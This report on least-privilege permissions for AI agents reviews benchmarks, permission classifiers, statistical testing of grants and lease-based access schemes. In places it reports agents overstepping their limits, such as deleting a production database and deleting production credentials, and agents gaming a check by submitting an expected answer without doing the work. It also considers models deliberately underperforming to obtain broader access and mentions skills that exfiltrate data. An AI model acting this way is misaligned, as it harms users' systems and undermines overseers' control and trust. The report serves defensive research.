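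Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the classifier to block tasks. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that were necessary, had to be at least 0.90. No tested configuration met both conditions. The trained classifier withheld a necessary permission from 21% of tasks at the main setting, and Claude Haiku did so for 11%.

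The evaluation compared predicted permissions with labels, so it doesn't show how many tasks an agent would complete or how many attacks would succeed. The classifier also relies on the task description, which an attacker may be able to alter.

### Policies without a performance requirement

Noyan's limit of 10% is the closest thing in these evaluations to a performance requirement fixed in advance, but it applies to the classifier, not to the agent's performance on the task. An agent can still fail with every permission it needs, or it might find a way to finish without one of the labelled permissions.

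With the other designs, researchers enforce a policy and then measure how much task success remains. Suppose a deployer had required 70% success on AgentDojo without attacks. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's test, Progent's grants would have narrowly missed this requirement, and AgentCap's would have exceeded it by about eight points. A deployer who puts performance first would then try to remove more authority from AgentCap's policies until success approached 70%. The researchers didn't try this, so nobody knows how much smaller AgentCap's grants could have been.

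The designs also do not prove that the task needs the authority they allow. Progent's solver can prove that a new policy is no wider than the old one, but the old one may already be too wide. PAuth's rules are exact for one translation of the task, but another way of doing the task might disclose less. Causal gating finds the lowest-scoring chain only among tools whose contracts and risk levels people have written correctly.

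A grant that fits the task can still allow harm. Progent doesn't protect against an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer one permitted product over another. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) adds that a call can comply with Progent's or MiniScope's rules even when the evidence for making it is out of date. An agent permitted to pay one invoice could pay it after the supplier has cancelled it.

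## Can the minimum grant be predicted from the task description?

Progent, PAuth and Noyan's classifier all turn a request into a grant before the agent starts work. The agent gets stuck if the grant is too narrow and has more authority than it needs if the grant is too broad. The models tested predict fairly well when a request names exactly what the user wants. On vaguer requests they do much worse, and a single grant often leaves out something the task needs while including something it doesn't.

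### What a request leaves open

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, the automatic process that turns source code into a working program. The request doesn't specify whether the agent may install packages or change settings. While working, the agent may discover that a change in a second repository broke the build, which no classifier could have predicted from the request. The agent could then fix the code in the second repository, which requires write access to it, or switch the build back to an older version of that code, which doesn't. An hour later, the same agent may be answering email, which requires different access.

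A general-purpose agent does the work of many conventional programs. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the authority it needs varies from task to task and may change as new subgoals appear.

A request can also leave out a limit that the user takes for granted. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that year at PocketOS. An agent working on a task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups. The user had meant only the staging environment, but nothing in the instruction enforced that.

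Even a correct list of operations doesn't always identify a single minimal grant. Xu found that up to a third of the tasks on Microsoft Graph have more than one. Microsoft's privilege scale is little help in choosing between them, since it can give the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses where a program can call the service) and one that reaches 355.

### The record of ordinary software

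A GitHub workflow is a script that runs automatically, for example to test code whenever someone changes it. Its author writes every step in advance, so the permissions it needs should be much easier to predict than an agent's. Yet *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, a 2022 study of 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories, found that 99.8% were over-privileged, with read-write access to the repository instead of read-only.

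A share that close to 100% probably reflects people leaving a default unchanged rather than hundreds of thousands of misjudgements. It is evidence that developers rarely narrow access when broad access works, but it doesn't show that they would have misjudged the access needed if they had tried to predict it. The figure is also four years old.

More recent research has tried to work out which permissions workflows need. For the current version of *Granite* (2025), researchers collected 500 workflows from popular repositories in October 2026 and split them into 12,915 jobs, or groups of steps that run together. They looked up the permissions for each ready-made step in a security knowledge base, and counted a job as over-privileged if any step could use a permission that only another step needed. By this stricter standard, a job can hold too much even if it uses every permission it has. The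 researchers excluded 22.3% of the jobs, for example because a job ran its own commands and the knowledge base doesn't list the permissions those need. Most of an agent's work is more like those excluded jobs than like a ready-made step.

### Asking a model to write the policy

Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested whether frontier models can predict the permissions a task needs. They gave the models a task and a terminal environment, and asked for a policy listing which files the agent could read, write or execute. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic terminal tasks and is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that Sharma and colleagues built for PAuth. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, whereas Shi and colleagues test whether a permission is necessary by removing it. Programs checked whether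 the task could be completed under the model's policy and whether an attack could succeed.

The models often omitted permissions that the task's chain of commands required, while granting access that was sensitive or that the task never used. For instance, a policy for running tests might forbid writing to a temporary folder the tests need but allow reading a file of passwords. Making the model grant more or less access overall might not correct either error.

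Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Each model became more consistent in its own kind of error. Some granted too much and exposed sensitive files, while others granted too little and broke the task. Yan and colleagues attribute these errors to the models trying to find every access the task needs and reject every access it doesn't at the same time. In their alternative, the model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might use. It then checks whether the task supports each entry and how sensitive the entry is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had tended to grant too little, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

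### Precise requests and vague ones

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) measures how the wording of a request affects which tools a model selects. Its benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas such as banking, healthcare and smart homes, with six tools in each area that return personal data. Precise, moderate and vague wordings of a request share one reference answer, which is the smallest set of tools that satisfies the user's literal words. Where possible, the researchers collected the model's whole plan before any tool ran, so the test is closer to predicting a grant than to choosing tools during a task.

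Across seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families, the average ratio of tools called to tools in the reference set ranged from 1.18 to 2.39. On precise requests, every model's ratio was close to 1, while on vague requests the average was about 2.7. For "Give me an update on my finances", the reference set contains only the tool that returns the checking balance. In a typical run, the model also fetched the user's transactions, savings balance, cards and account details, which include part of a Social Security number.

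A low ratio can reflect missed tools as well as restraint. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio but called only 80% of the tools it needed. GLM-5.2 called 98% of the tools it needed, but its ratio was 1.96.

The reference answers are debatable, because someone who asks for an update on their finances may well want their savings balance. Vague requests are scored against the answers for their precise versions, so part of the measured excess comes from the scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked people to judge 340 of the surplus calls as if they had made the request themselves. The raters judged 93.3% of the surplus calls on precise requests to be unwanted, compared with 63.9% on vague requests. They wanted 15.6% of the surplus calls on vague requests and were neutral about the rest. Most of the excess is therefore real, but a vague request may not have a minimum that all users would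 accept.

A separate step for removing access helped, as it did in Yan and colleagues' tests. On moderate and vague requests, four models had an average ratio of 2.28. Asking them to justify each planned call raised it to 2.42, apparently because the models treated a written reason as permission. Asking them to remove unjustified calls lowered it to 1.74. Asking for both lowered it to 1.68, but the share of needed tools that the models called fell from 94% to 89%.

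*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a choice between narrow and broad ways to do the same job. In one test, the model chose among 20 "skills" (written instructions for a type of task). In the other, it received a skill whose limits were set out in plain language and chose among 56 to 62 tools. The skills and tools had five levels of privilege, from viewing data to bulk or administrative control, but the models didn't see the levels. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, all of which now have stronger successors.

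| Choice | Type of request | Failure rates of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Clear | 3.3% to 16.7% |
| Skill | Wording implies a wider scope than needed | 75.3% to 87.3% |
| Tools | Clear | 4.5% to 50.9% |
| Tools | A broader tool needs fewer inputs | 75.0% to 97.8% |
| Tools | Request is close to the skill's stated limit | 71.1% to 96.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models err "always toward more privilege, never toward less", but their own figures show that 5% to 11% of skill choices and 17% to 29% of tool choices granted too little privilege. These are the choices left after subtracting the failures and exact matches from the total, since the failure rate counts only excessive choices and missing answers. The tool test also counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privilege, even if another set of equally low privilege would have worked, so it probably overstates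 how often the models chose too much privilege.

### How the costs decide which way to lean

A missing permission costs time, while a surplus one usually costs nothing and occasionally a great deal. Zhang and colleagues use a standard rule from decision theory to explain why models call too many tools, and a deployer can use the same rule to decide on permissions. Let θ be the probability that the task needs a permission, c⁻ the cost of withholding it when the task needs it, and c⁺ the cost of granting it when the task doesn't. Withholding has an expected cost of θc⁻ and granting has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺, so the deployer should grant the permission if

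> θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

Suppose that a missing permission takes up $4 of an employee's time. Unneeded access to a calendar has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1,000 leak, for an expected cost of 10 cents. Unneeded access to a salary database has the same chance of causing a $160,000 leak, for an expected cost of $16. With these invented figures, the thresholds are:

| Permission | Cost if missing | Expected cost if surplus | Grant if the probability of need is above |
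|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | $4 | $0.10 | 2.4% |
| Salary database | $4 | $16 | 80% |

If a classifier gives calendar access and database access each a 50% chance of being necessary, the deployer should grant the calendar and withhold the database. It therefore makes little sense to be generous or strict with the grant as a whole. But the threshold for granting each permission depends on the chance of a leak, which a deployer can only guess. If leaks were ten times as likely, the thresholds would rise to 20% for the calendar and about 98% for the database. The rule also ignores dangerous combinations of permissions.

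Noyan tested both flat thresholds and thresholds that were higher for riskier permissions. Stricter thresholds left more tasks without a permission they needed, and looser ones led to more unneeded permissions. The table shows five of the twelve combinations of classifier and setting. Surplus risk gives each unneeded permission 1, 2 or 3 points according to its danger. The last column is calculated from Noyan's results.

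| Classifier and setting | Tasks missing a permission, per 100 | Surplus risk, per 100 tasks | Added risk for each task rescued, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, strictest | 27 | 42 | – |
| RoBERTa, recommended | 21 | 53 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, same thresholds | 14 | 91 | 5.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, looser | 11 | 112 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 10 | 288 | 176 |

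The first few rescued tasks add little risk, but the last one adds as much as needlessly granting a top-risk permission 59 times. However, a difference of one task in a test of 100 could easily be due to chance.

A deployer who has fixed p₀ can choose the strictest setting that meets it, without deciding how heavily to penalize a missing permission. Suppose that an agent completes 95% of the tasks for which it has every necessary permission, and none of the others. Its overall success rates with the five settings would be about 69%, 75%, 82%, 85% and 86%. If p₀ is 80%, the deployer should choose the third setting, which has a surplus risk of 91. If p₀ is 85%, only the loosest setting is sufficient, since the fourth falls just short at 84.6%. Raising p₀ from 80% to 85% would therefore more than triple the surplus risk.

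A better classifier might not improve the trade-off much. Noyan found that three permissions, for reading databases, email and internal wiki pages, accounted for 58% of the unnecessary grants at the recommended setting. The database permission covers both harmless and confidential tables, so the classifier can't grant access to only the harmless ones. Noyan recommends splitting such permissions into narrower ones. The missing permissions were harder to fix because they were spread almost evenly over twelve types. In a hypothetical version that used a fixed allowlist for external email, the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%, and fewer of the granted permissions were unnecessary.

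### Would clearer requests solve the problem?

If vague wording causes most of the errors, users could write clearer requests, and there is good evidence that this helps. The models in Zhang and colleagues' tests called few surplus tools when requests were precise, and PAuth could authorise every task once the wording was complete.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran coding agents on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one stated what the user authorised. Removing the statement raised the share of Claude Code runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1%. In a larger test on several agents, the increase was 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model that they ran in more than one agent. In one scenario, the user asked Claude Code to tidy a folder, and it deleted the only copy of the production credentials.

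But somebody has to work out the right scope before writing such a statement. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent given one matches its text instead of inferring the limits. The user has then made the prediction the system was supposed to make.

The statement may also have to be exact. When Zhang and colleagues told models exactly which tools they could use, the ratio of called to needed tools was 0.96, and the models called 95% of the tools they needed. When the list included extra tools, the models used more of them, roughly in proportion to the number added. A general instruction to access the minimum data and follow least privilege was easier to write but less effective. It reduced the average ratio from 1.72 to 1.18, and the models called only 86% of the tools they needed.

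Clear wording is not always enough either. Even on clear requests, nine of the ten models in *FORTIS* failed at least 19% of the time when choosing tools. Ji and colleagues varied the instructions they gave agents for 69 types of software operations task, keeping each environment fixed. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe and successful, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. But the agent exceeded the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs with a named target. Some of those instructions were vague in other respects, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, running without any confirmation of their actions.

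The rate of scope violations also varied by type of system. Agents exceeded their scope in 16.0% of runs on software release tasks and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, though the second category contained few tasks. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls. Deleting one expired file affects only that file, while changing a shared alert or capacity setting can affect other services. If the only available permission covers the shared setting, the agent needs a broad grant even when the request is clear.

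An agent can also ask the user for the missing details. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more damage. The share of runs in which the agent asked ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Questions take up the user's time. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks prevented.

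Asking the user questions can only reveal what they already know. The user who asked the agent to fix the failing build can name the build's repository, but not the second repository where the agent will later find the cause.

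## Can testing find the smallest sufficient grant?

A trial run might have shown that the cause of the failing build was in a second repository. A deployer who can't predict which grant will suffice can test one by running the agent on typical tasks and comparing its success rate with p₀. Testing several grants should show which is the smallest that suffices, but there are far too many possible grants to try them all, and each takes dozens of runs to test properly. The result also holds only for the agent and the kind of task tested.

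### Twelve agents under three security policies

*Permission Denied*, published in August 2026, tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks using Boundary-Bench, a tool that imposes security policies on an existing benchmark. Each agent was a model together with the software that runs it. There were three policies, each stricter than the one before:

- **Unrestricted:** the agent runs as root, the administrator account, with open internet access and a writable file system.
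- **No root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user.
- **Strictest:** the agent is an ordinary user, can reach only 205 listed internet domains, and can write only to its workspace and a few other folders.

The agents got no warning of these limits and met them only as ordinary error messages. Each agent attempted each task three times per policy. Under the strictest policy, every agent succeeded less often and cost more to run. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Five of the 12 agents did as follows:

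| Model | Success, unrestricted | Success, no root | Success, strictest | Rise in cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |

Part of the loss was unavoidable, because the strictest policy blocked seven tasks by design. Six required the agent to write to a place the policy made read-only, and the seventh required a file from a website outside the permitted list. The remaining 82 tasks were solvable, 50 with the benchmark's own solution and 32 with a solution the researchers wrote to fit the policy. On those 82 tasks, the agents lost between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

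Suppose a deployer requires 70% success across all 89 tasks. The strictest policy then grants enough authority for Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Eight other agents reach 70% only with root access, and the remaining two don't reach it under any of the policies. The authority these tasks need therefore depends on which agent does them.

The agents differ because a narrow grant often blocks the usual way of doing a task but still allows a harder one. Some agents find the harder way, while others run out of time or produce a wrong solution. Few give up early. Grok 4.5 kept most of its success rate by working much harder, which raised the cost of one pass through the benchmark from $46 to $123. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per policy on each of two tasks. The median cost roughly tripled on both, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, but success stayed at 84% on one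 task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. A deployer who removes permissions may therefore have to pay for a stronger model or for more effort from the model.

Removing root access caused most of the drop in success. Averaged over the 12 agents, the success rate was about 74% without restrictions, 61% without root and 59% under the strictest policy, which also restricted the network and the file system.

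A deployer can also get a good idea of which tasks a policy will affect, before paying for any agent runs, by checking whether the benchmark's own solution still works under that policy. Under the strictest policy, the agents' success barely changed on tasks where that solution still worked, from 73.8% to 71.8%. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where that solution failed but the task was still solvable.

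All of these figures depend on the checks that decide whether an attempt succeeded. In one task, agents had to build the SQLite database program, and the check looked for it only where root would have installed it. Under the strictest policy the success rate was 0%, but it rose to 80.6% when the researchers also accepted a copy in the agent's workspace. A deployer who trusted the original check would have concluded that the task needs root. Another check could make access to a dataset look unnecessary. In 13 attempts, agents passed the task of counting the dataset's tokens by submitting the expected number, and in at least one of those attempts the agent had never obtained the dataset.

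### Removing one permission at a time

Boundary-Bench compares whole policies. To find out which permissions within a grant matter, Shi and colleagues remove them individually. Their system, Aletheia, which dates from September 2026, tests the access that a project's instruction files request, in four steps:

1. A language model translates the file's requests into a list of permissions.
2. The agent carries out a task in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with all of those permissions.
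3. Aletheia restores the project, removes one permission and runs the same task with the same instructions. It repeats this for every permission, each time starting from the full list.
4. If the full run and a restricted run both pass the same tests, Aletheia reports the missing permission as unnecessary for that task and flags the file.

Testing a file with n permissions takes n + 1 runs. Aletheia also checks that each removal reduces access. Deleting the permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder, so a successful run would not show that the task can be done without access to that file.

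Aletheia flagged all 314 files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. The harmless files took an average of 44 seconds and cost an average of $0.22 each. But Shi and colleagues used only one model, GPT-5.5, and one task, renaming a function. That task needs so little access that almost any request to read credentials or contact a server is unnecessary. Judging a file would be harder if the task needed to contact some servers and not others.

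Each restricted grant also got only one run. If removing a permission cut the agent's success rate from 95% to 60%, the agent would still have a 60% chance of passing that run, which would make the permission look unnecessary.

Testing on a single task can also mislead, because an action that is unnecessary for one request may be essential for the next. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for the skills that people install to extend an agent, which can contain code as well as instructions. One published skill records a user's working sessions and charts them. It also includes instructions to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram and to collect the computer's command history. SkillScope generates a range of user requests from the steps in each skill, then replays them without the suspect action. It counts an action as over-privileged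 if the request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it.

Wu and colleagues found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or just under 10%. SkillScope keeps these actions in the skill but rewrites it so that the agent can reach them only when the task calls for them. In a separate test, this prevented 88.56% of the over-privileged actions, and the agent still completed every legitimate task.

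### From single removals to a minimal grant

Removing each permission in turn from the full list doesn't reveal a minimal grant when some permissions can replace each other, as with the two editing tools in Shi and colleagues' example. Suppose an agent has a file editor, a code-search tool and a shell that can run any command. It can rename a function with the shell alone or with the other two tools together, so it can still do the task if any one of the three is removed, and each looks unnecessary.

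The remedy is to make the removals cumulative. The deployer starts from a sufficient grant and removes the permissions one at a time. If the agent still succeeds, the deployer leaves that permission out for good. Otherwise, the deployer puts it back before removing the next one.

| Permission removed | Each removal from the full list | Cumulative, shell first | Cumulative, shell last |
|---|---|---|---|
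| Shell | Succeeds | Succeeds, stays out | Fails, goes back |
| File editor | Succeeds | Fails, goes back | Succeeds, stays out |
| Code search | Succeeds | Fails, goes back | Succeeds, stays out |
| Final grant | None identified | Editor and search | Shell |

One pass is enough to find a minimal grant if extra permissions never make the agent worse. Suppose the tester removes the shell first, then restores the editor because the agent fails without it. During that failed test, the agent had every other permission in the final grant, so it would also fail if the editor were removed at the end. For an agent with 40 tools, this method takes 40 tests after the first, compared with about a trillion to try every combination.

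Which minimal grant the deployer gets depends on the order in which they try removing permissions. If they try removing the shell last, the agent ends up with fewer permissions but far more authority. It makes sense to try removing the most dangerous permissions first, although this won't always produce the grant with the least total authority.

Finding the smallest sufficient grant is much harder. Even when the deployer knows which operations the task needs, choosing the least permissive set of permissions that covers them, as MiniScope's solver does, is a set cover problem. Set cover is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, though small cases are often manageable.

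A deployer who relies on trial runs has less information, because a run shows whether a grant works but not which operations each permission contributes. If an agent succeeds with any 21 of its 40 tools and fails with any 19, the deployer would have to test all 138 billion sets of 20 to be sure that none works.

Extra permissions sometimes make an agent worse, as Paturi and colleagues found. *InData* (2025), a test of data analysis with tools, gave models either 100 tools or only those in a verified solution. The large models did better with all 100, but the small model xLAM-1B answered 11.1% of easy questions correctly with the full set and 42.8% with the reduced one. With such a model, a removal pass could fail at the start or stop too soon, because the agent may fail with 60 tools and succeed with five. If the deployer has a working solution to a typical task, it is also worth testing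 the small grant that the solution uses.

*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by training a model to predict whether an agent would succeed with a given set of tools. The researchers used three benchmarks with 325 tasks and 160 tools in total, and made 512 sandbox runs on each. They favoured runs with few tools, because removing one tool from a full set reveals little about how the agent would perform with only a few. The predictions were 88.7% accurate when one or two tools were missing and 81.4% accurate when the agent had only 20% to 40% of its tools.

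PRISM then looks for the set of tools that gives an attacker the least reach while keeping predicted success above a threshold, which is very close to the performance-first problem. Reach is the share of high-risk tools an attacker could get to after taking over one tool. The average role ended up with 9.9 tools instead of 45.7, and the success rate was 78.2%, compared with 79.4% for agents with every tool. Across the thresholds tested, as success fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, the attacker's reach fell by about a third, from 21.8% to 14.2%. The models tested date from 2024, and PRISM's training assumes that extra tools do no harm, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge is sometimes false.

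### Trimming from usage logs

Cloud providers offer a way to cut permissions without trial runs. In June 2024, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2024), announced a service that compares a customer's policies with recorded activity and recommends narrower ones. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a related feature that drafts a policy from up to 90 days of logs. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a service that compares the permissions an account holds with those it used over the past 90 days and suggests a smaller role, which a person has to approve.

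Usage logs are easy to collect and come from real work, but they record what an agent used, which may be more than it needed. Luo and colleagues describe an assistant with 47 tools that has to find a failed software release in the system's logs and file a bug report. In 31% of runs with full access, it searched those logs through a terminal, so a method based on usage would keep the terminal. When the researchers removed the terminal, the assistant read a copy of the logs in cloud storage and did about as well. Removing the tool that reads cloud storage cut its success rate from 93% to 5%.

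Logs can also miss permissions that are rarely needed. A job that runs once a year has about a 25% chance of falling within a given 90-day window, so a policy based on that window would usually block it. Google Cloud tries to correct for this with a machine-learning model that predicts which unused permissions an account will need, partly from patterns in other customers' usage. Customers can shorten the waiting period for some recommendations to 30 days, but the company warns that doing so may make them less accurate. In Luo and colleagues' tests, two methods that derived roles from call records reached success rates of only 64.2% and 67.8%, and still left the agent about 20 tools per role. The methods removed tools that the agent needed but seldom used, and kept risky ones that it used often.

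A log may also be incomplete or misleading. The policies that AWS generates leave out some activity, including individual operations on stored data, so a customer has to add those permissions by hand. The service also reviews denied attempts, so if a prompt injection made an agent try something forbidden, the attempt could influence the suggested policy. Logs are more useful for choosing which permissions to test first than for deciding which to remove.

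### How many runs are enough?

Suppose p₀ is 95%. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 95% would succeed n times in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, and

> 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If the agent's true success rate were 95% or lower, 59 straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time, so a deployer who sees them can claim at least 95% success with 95% confidence. If the agent fails once, the same claim requires 93 runs, and if it fails twice, 124. At the same confidence level, three successes out of three on one Boundary-Bench task support a claim of only at least 37% success, and Aletheia's single run supports a claim of at least 5%.

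The runs also have to resemble the agent's future work. Fifty-nine successes at renaming the same function are weak evidence about other programming tasks, so the deployer should draw the tasks at random from the kind the agent will handle.

A grant that is good enough often fails a short test. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row. Almost half the time, the deployer would reject the agent's grant and move to a larger one than it needs. With 181 runs and up to four failures allowed, the deployer can make the same claim with the same confidence, and the 99% agent passes about 96% of the time. Running fewer tests to save money can therefore lead the deployer to grant more authority than the agent needs.

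### Which grant to test first

The more grants a deployer tests, the more likely it is that an insufficient one will pass by luck. Suppose the deployer has ten grants, each containing the one before, and tests them from the smallest up until one passes. If the agent's true success rate is 95% or just below under each of the first nine, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one does is about 36%.

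The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error equally among the ten tests. Each grant then has to pass at the 0.5% level, which takes 104 straight successes instead of 59.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative, fixed sequence testing, which needs no correction. The deployer fixes the order of the grants before seeing any results, starting with the one most likely to pass. For a performance requirement, that is normally the largest. The deployer then tests the grants in order, stops at the first one that fails to achieve 59 straight successes, and keeps the last one that passed.

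This works because the deployer can accept an insufficient grant only if the first insufficient one on the list passes, which has less than a 5% chance of happening. Every grant before that one is sufficient, so accepting those is no mistake. The risk of accepting any insufficient grant therefore stays below 5%, however long the list is.

*Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the same procedure to choose how many items to recommend. It starts with short lists, which are most likely to keep errors low, and lengthens them until the test fails. With grants, the search has to run from large to small, because a deployer starting with the smallest grant would probably see it fail at once and have to stop with nothing approved.

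This order reverses the accuracy-first search and starts with the most authority, so it belongs in a sandbox, where an agent with too much access can't harm anyone. If the trials involve real customers or accounts, the deployer should work up from the smallest grant and accept the larger number of runs. Testing ten grants with 59 runs each would cost about $100 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $2,500 with Claude Fable 5, based on Boundary-Bench's average cost per attempt under the strictest policy. With 104 runs each, the tests would cost about $180 and $4,400.

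Grants don't always form a single list. After the full grant passes, one series of cuts might remove write access while another removes contact with outside services. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a method in which a successful test passes its share of the permitted error to the tests that follow. If the deployer divides the 5% equally between the two series, each grant needs 72 straight successes. The deployer can then choose any grant that passed, even after looking at the results, and could pick the one that would do the least damage in an attacker's hands.

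A cumulative removal pass doesn't fit fixed sequence testing directly, because the result of each removal determines the next grant. The deployer can first use a few runs per removal to find a promising series of grants, then test that series from the largest grant down with fresh runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly set aside part of their data to choose a testing order.

### When a result expires

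A test result applies to one combination of model and surrounding software, and changing either can make the result obsolete. In *Permission Denied*, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of unrestricted attempts with OpenAI's Codex software and 34.5% with xAI's Grok Build. The agent can also change without the deployer's involvement. During those tests, Anthropic's safety system routed 29.9% of the requests meant for Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic adjusted that system, the product's success rate could change. After an update, the deployer can check the current grant with 59 new runs before deciding whether to repeat the whole search. A better model may also need less authority than the old one.

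New tools can make an existing permission redundant or distract the agent. The agent's recent history can also affect its performance. When Paturi and colleagues repeated their questions after one successful tool call in the same conversation, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool became available, but lost 232 others. A test result from a fresh session may therefore not hold later in a long session.

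The tasks may change as well. Luo and colleagues assume a stable mix of tasks and warn that success will fall if many new kinds of task appear while the grant stays the same. They also note that simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, so a grant that suffices in a sandbox may be too small for real use.

These tests all assume that the agent behaves the same way under test as at work. Paturi and colleagues cite research in which capable models deliberately underperformed, but only after being instructed or trained to do so. If a model did this on its own initiative whenever it had a narrow grant, it would appear to need a broader one, and the deployer would provide it. Setting a ceiling on the grant before testing limits how much authority an agent could gain by failing.

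## Can an agent start with little authority and acquire more as it works?

The agent fixing the failing build could ask for access to the second repository when it discovers the need, instead of starting with access to every repository. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) measured how much asking helps on 37 short coding tasks, which the model Qwen3-Coder 30B attempted five times each. Many of the tasks needed a file outside the agent's starting grant. With a narrow grant that never changed, the agent completed 21% of runs. It completed 87% when it could request additions that a written contract for the task allowed, and 97% with full access.

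With full access, the agent also went outside the contract in 8% of runs. It never did so under the other two grants, but that was almost guaranteed because the same contract set the limits and scored the runs. On these figures, a deployer who requires 85% success can start the agent with little authority and let it ask for more, while one who requires 95% would need a better contract or a broader grant.

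### Access on demand

Security engineers call this just-in-time access. A system issues a permission when an action needs it and withdraws it afterwards, so the user has no standing privileges. Surapani and colleagues argue that standing privileges suit agents badly, because the tools, objects or sub-agents a task will require aren't known in advance. In the approach they describe, the system decides on each proposed call by checking its arguments, its timing, where the request came from, and whether it fits the authority the user delegated.

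The agent needs some credential to make its first request, and if that credential is powerful, the deployer has recreated standing privilege. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate the identity that proves which agent is asking from the authority to act, which the system issues only after evaluating the request. They also point out that no widely used vocabulary exists for stating a purpose that a human has approved. A service can check that a token permits writing to a repository, but not whether the change helps to fix the build.

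Existing products grant time-limited access automatically, after approval, or not at all, depending on the user's role or the sensitivity of the resource. They don't charge for this access, so the hundredth request is as easy to make as the first. An older line of research proposed charging users for access.

### Paying for access

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that intelligence agencies measure access in risk tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document, in electronic form only, for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and anyone who ran out would have to ask a manager. Researchers later proposed a market in which employees could buy tokens, and a scheme that rewarded people for finishing a job under its risk budget and punished them for exceeding it.

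*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) builds the idea into role-based access control. It cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals where about 74% of staff could override a refusal if they thought a patient's care required it. Overrides accounted for 17% of all record accesses, and in a single month staff used them to open 54% of active records. There were too many overrides for anyone to realistically check them for misuse.

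Salim and colleagues use roles to set the price of access instead of deciding who gets in. A doctor whose role covers a record pays the base price to open it, and a colleague whose role doesn't cover it can still open it at a higher price. Everyone has a limited budget, so nobody can copy the whole database. The budget also limits the misuse of permissions that people already hold, whereas the token market and the risk-budget scheme charged only for access beyond the usual limits.

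Researchers proposing these schemes worried that constant spending decisions would burden users, and that people would spend whatever was left of their budgets just before it expired. Parkinson and colleagues argue that agents largely avoid both problems, because software can compare prices at every step without tiring and its budget can refill continuously. But Salim and colleagues expected people to save their budgets partly because overspending would attract an audit. An agent doesn't fear an audit, so something outside it has to enforce its budget.

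### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026 Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa combined these ideas in a proposal they call elastic least privilege. An agent always holds a small baseline of authority and can request more within limits its owner sets. The organisation's ceiling rules out some operations and combinations, including the combination of three properties that Meta's Rule of Two prohibits. Any authority above the baseline is temporary, and an issuer outside the model grants and withdraws the credentials.

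Each leased permission x has a power w(x), for which the authors suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The longest lease is 60/w(x) minutes, which gives an hour for reading and 20 minutes for writing. While the agent holds leases, it pays for them by the minute:

> cost rate = s × (the sum of h × w(x) over all current leases)

The multiplier s, called stiffness, rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, then

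> s = 1 / (1 − φ)

If the agent has one of the three forbidden properties, s is 1.5, and if it has two, s is 3. It can't acquire the third at all. Because s multiplies the cost of every lease, acquiring a second property also doubles the cost of the leases the agent already holds.

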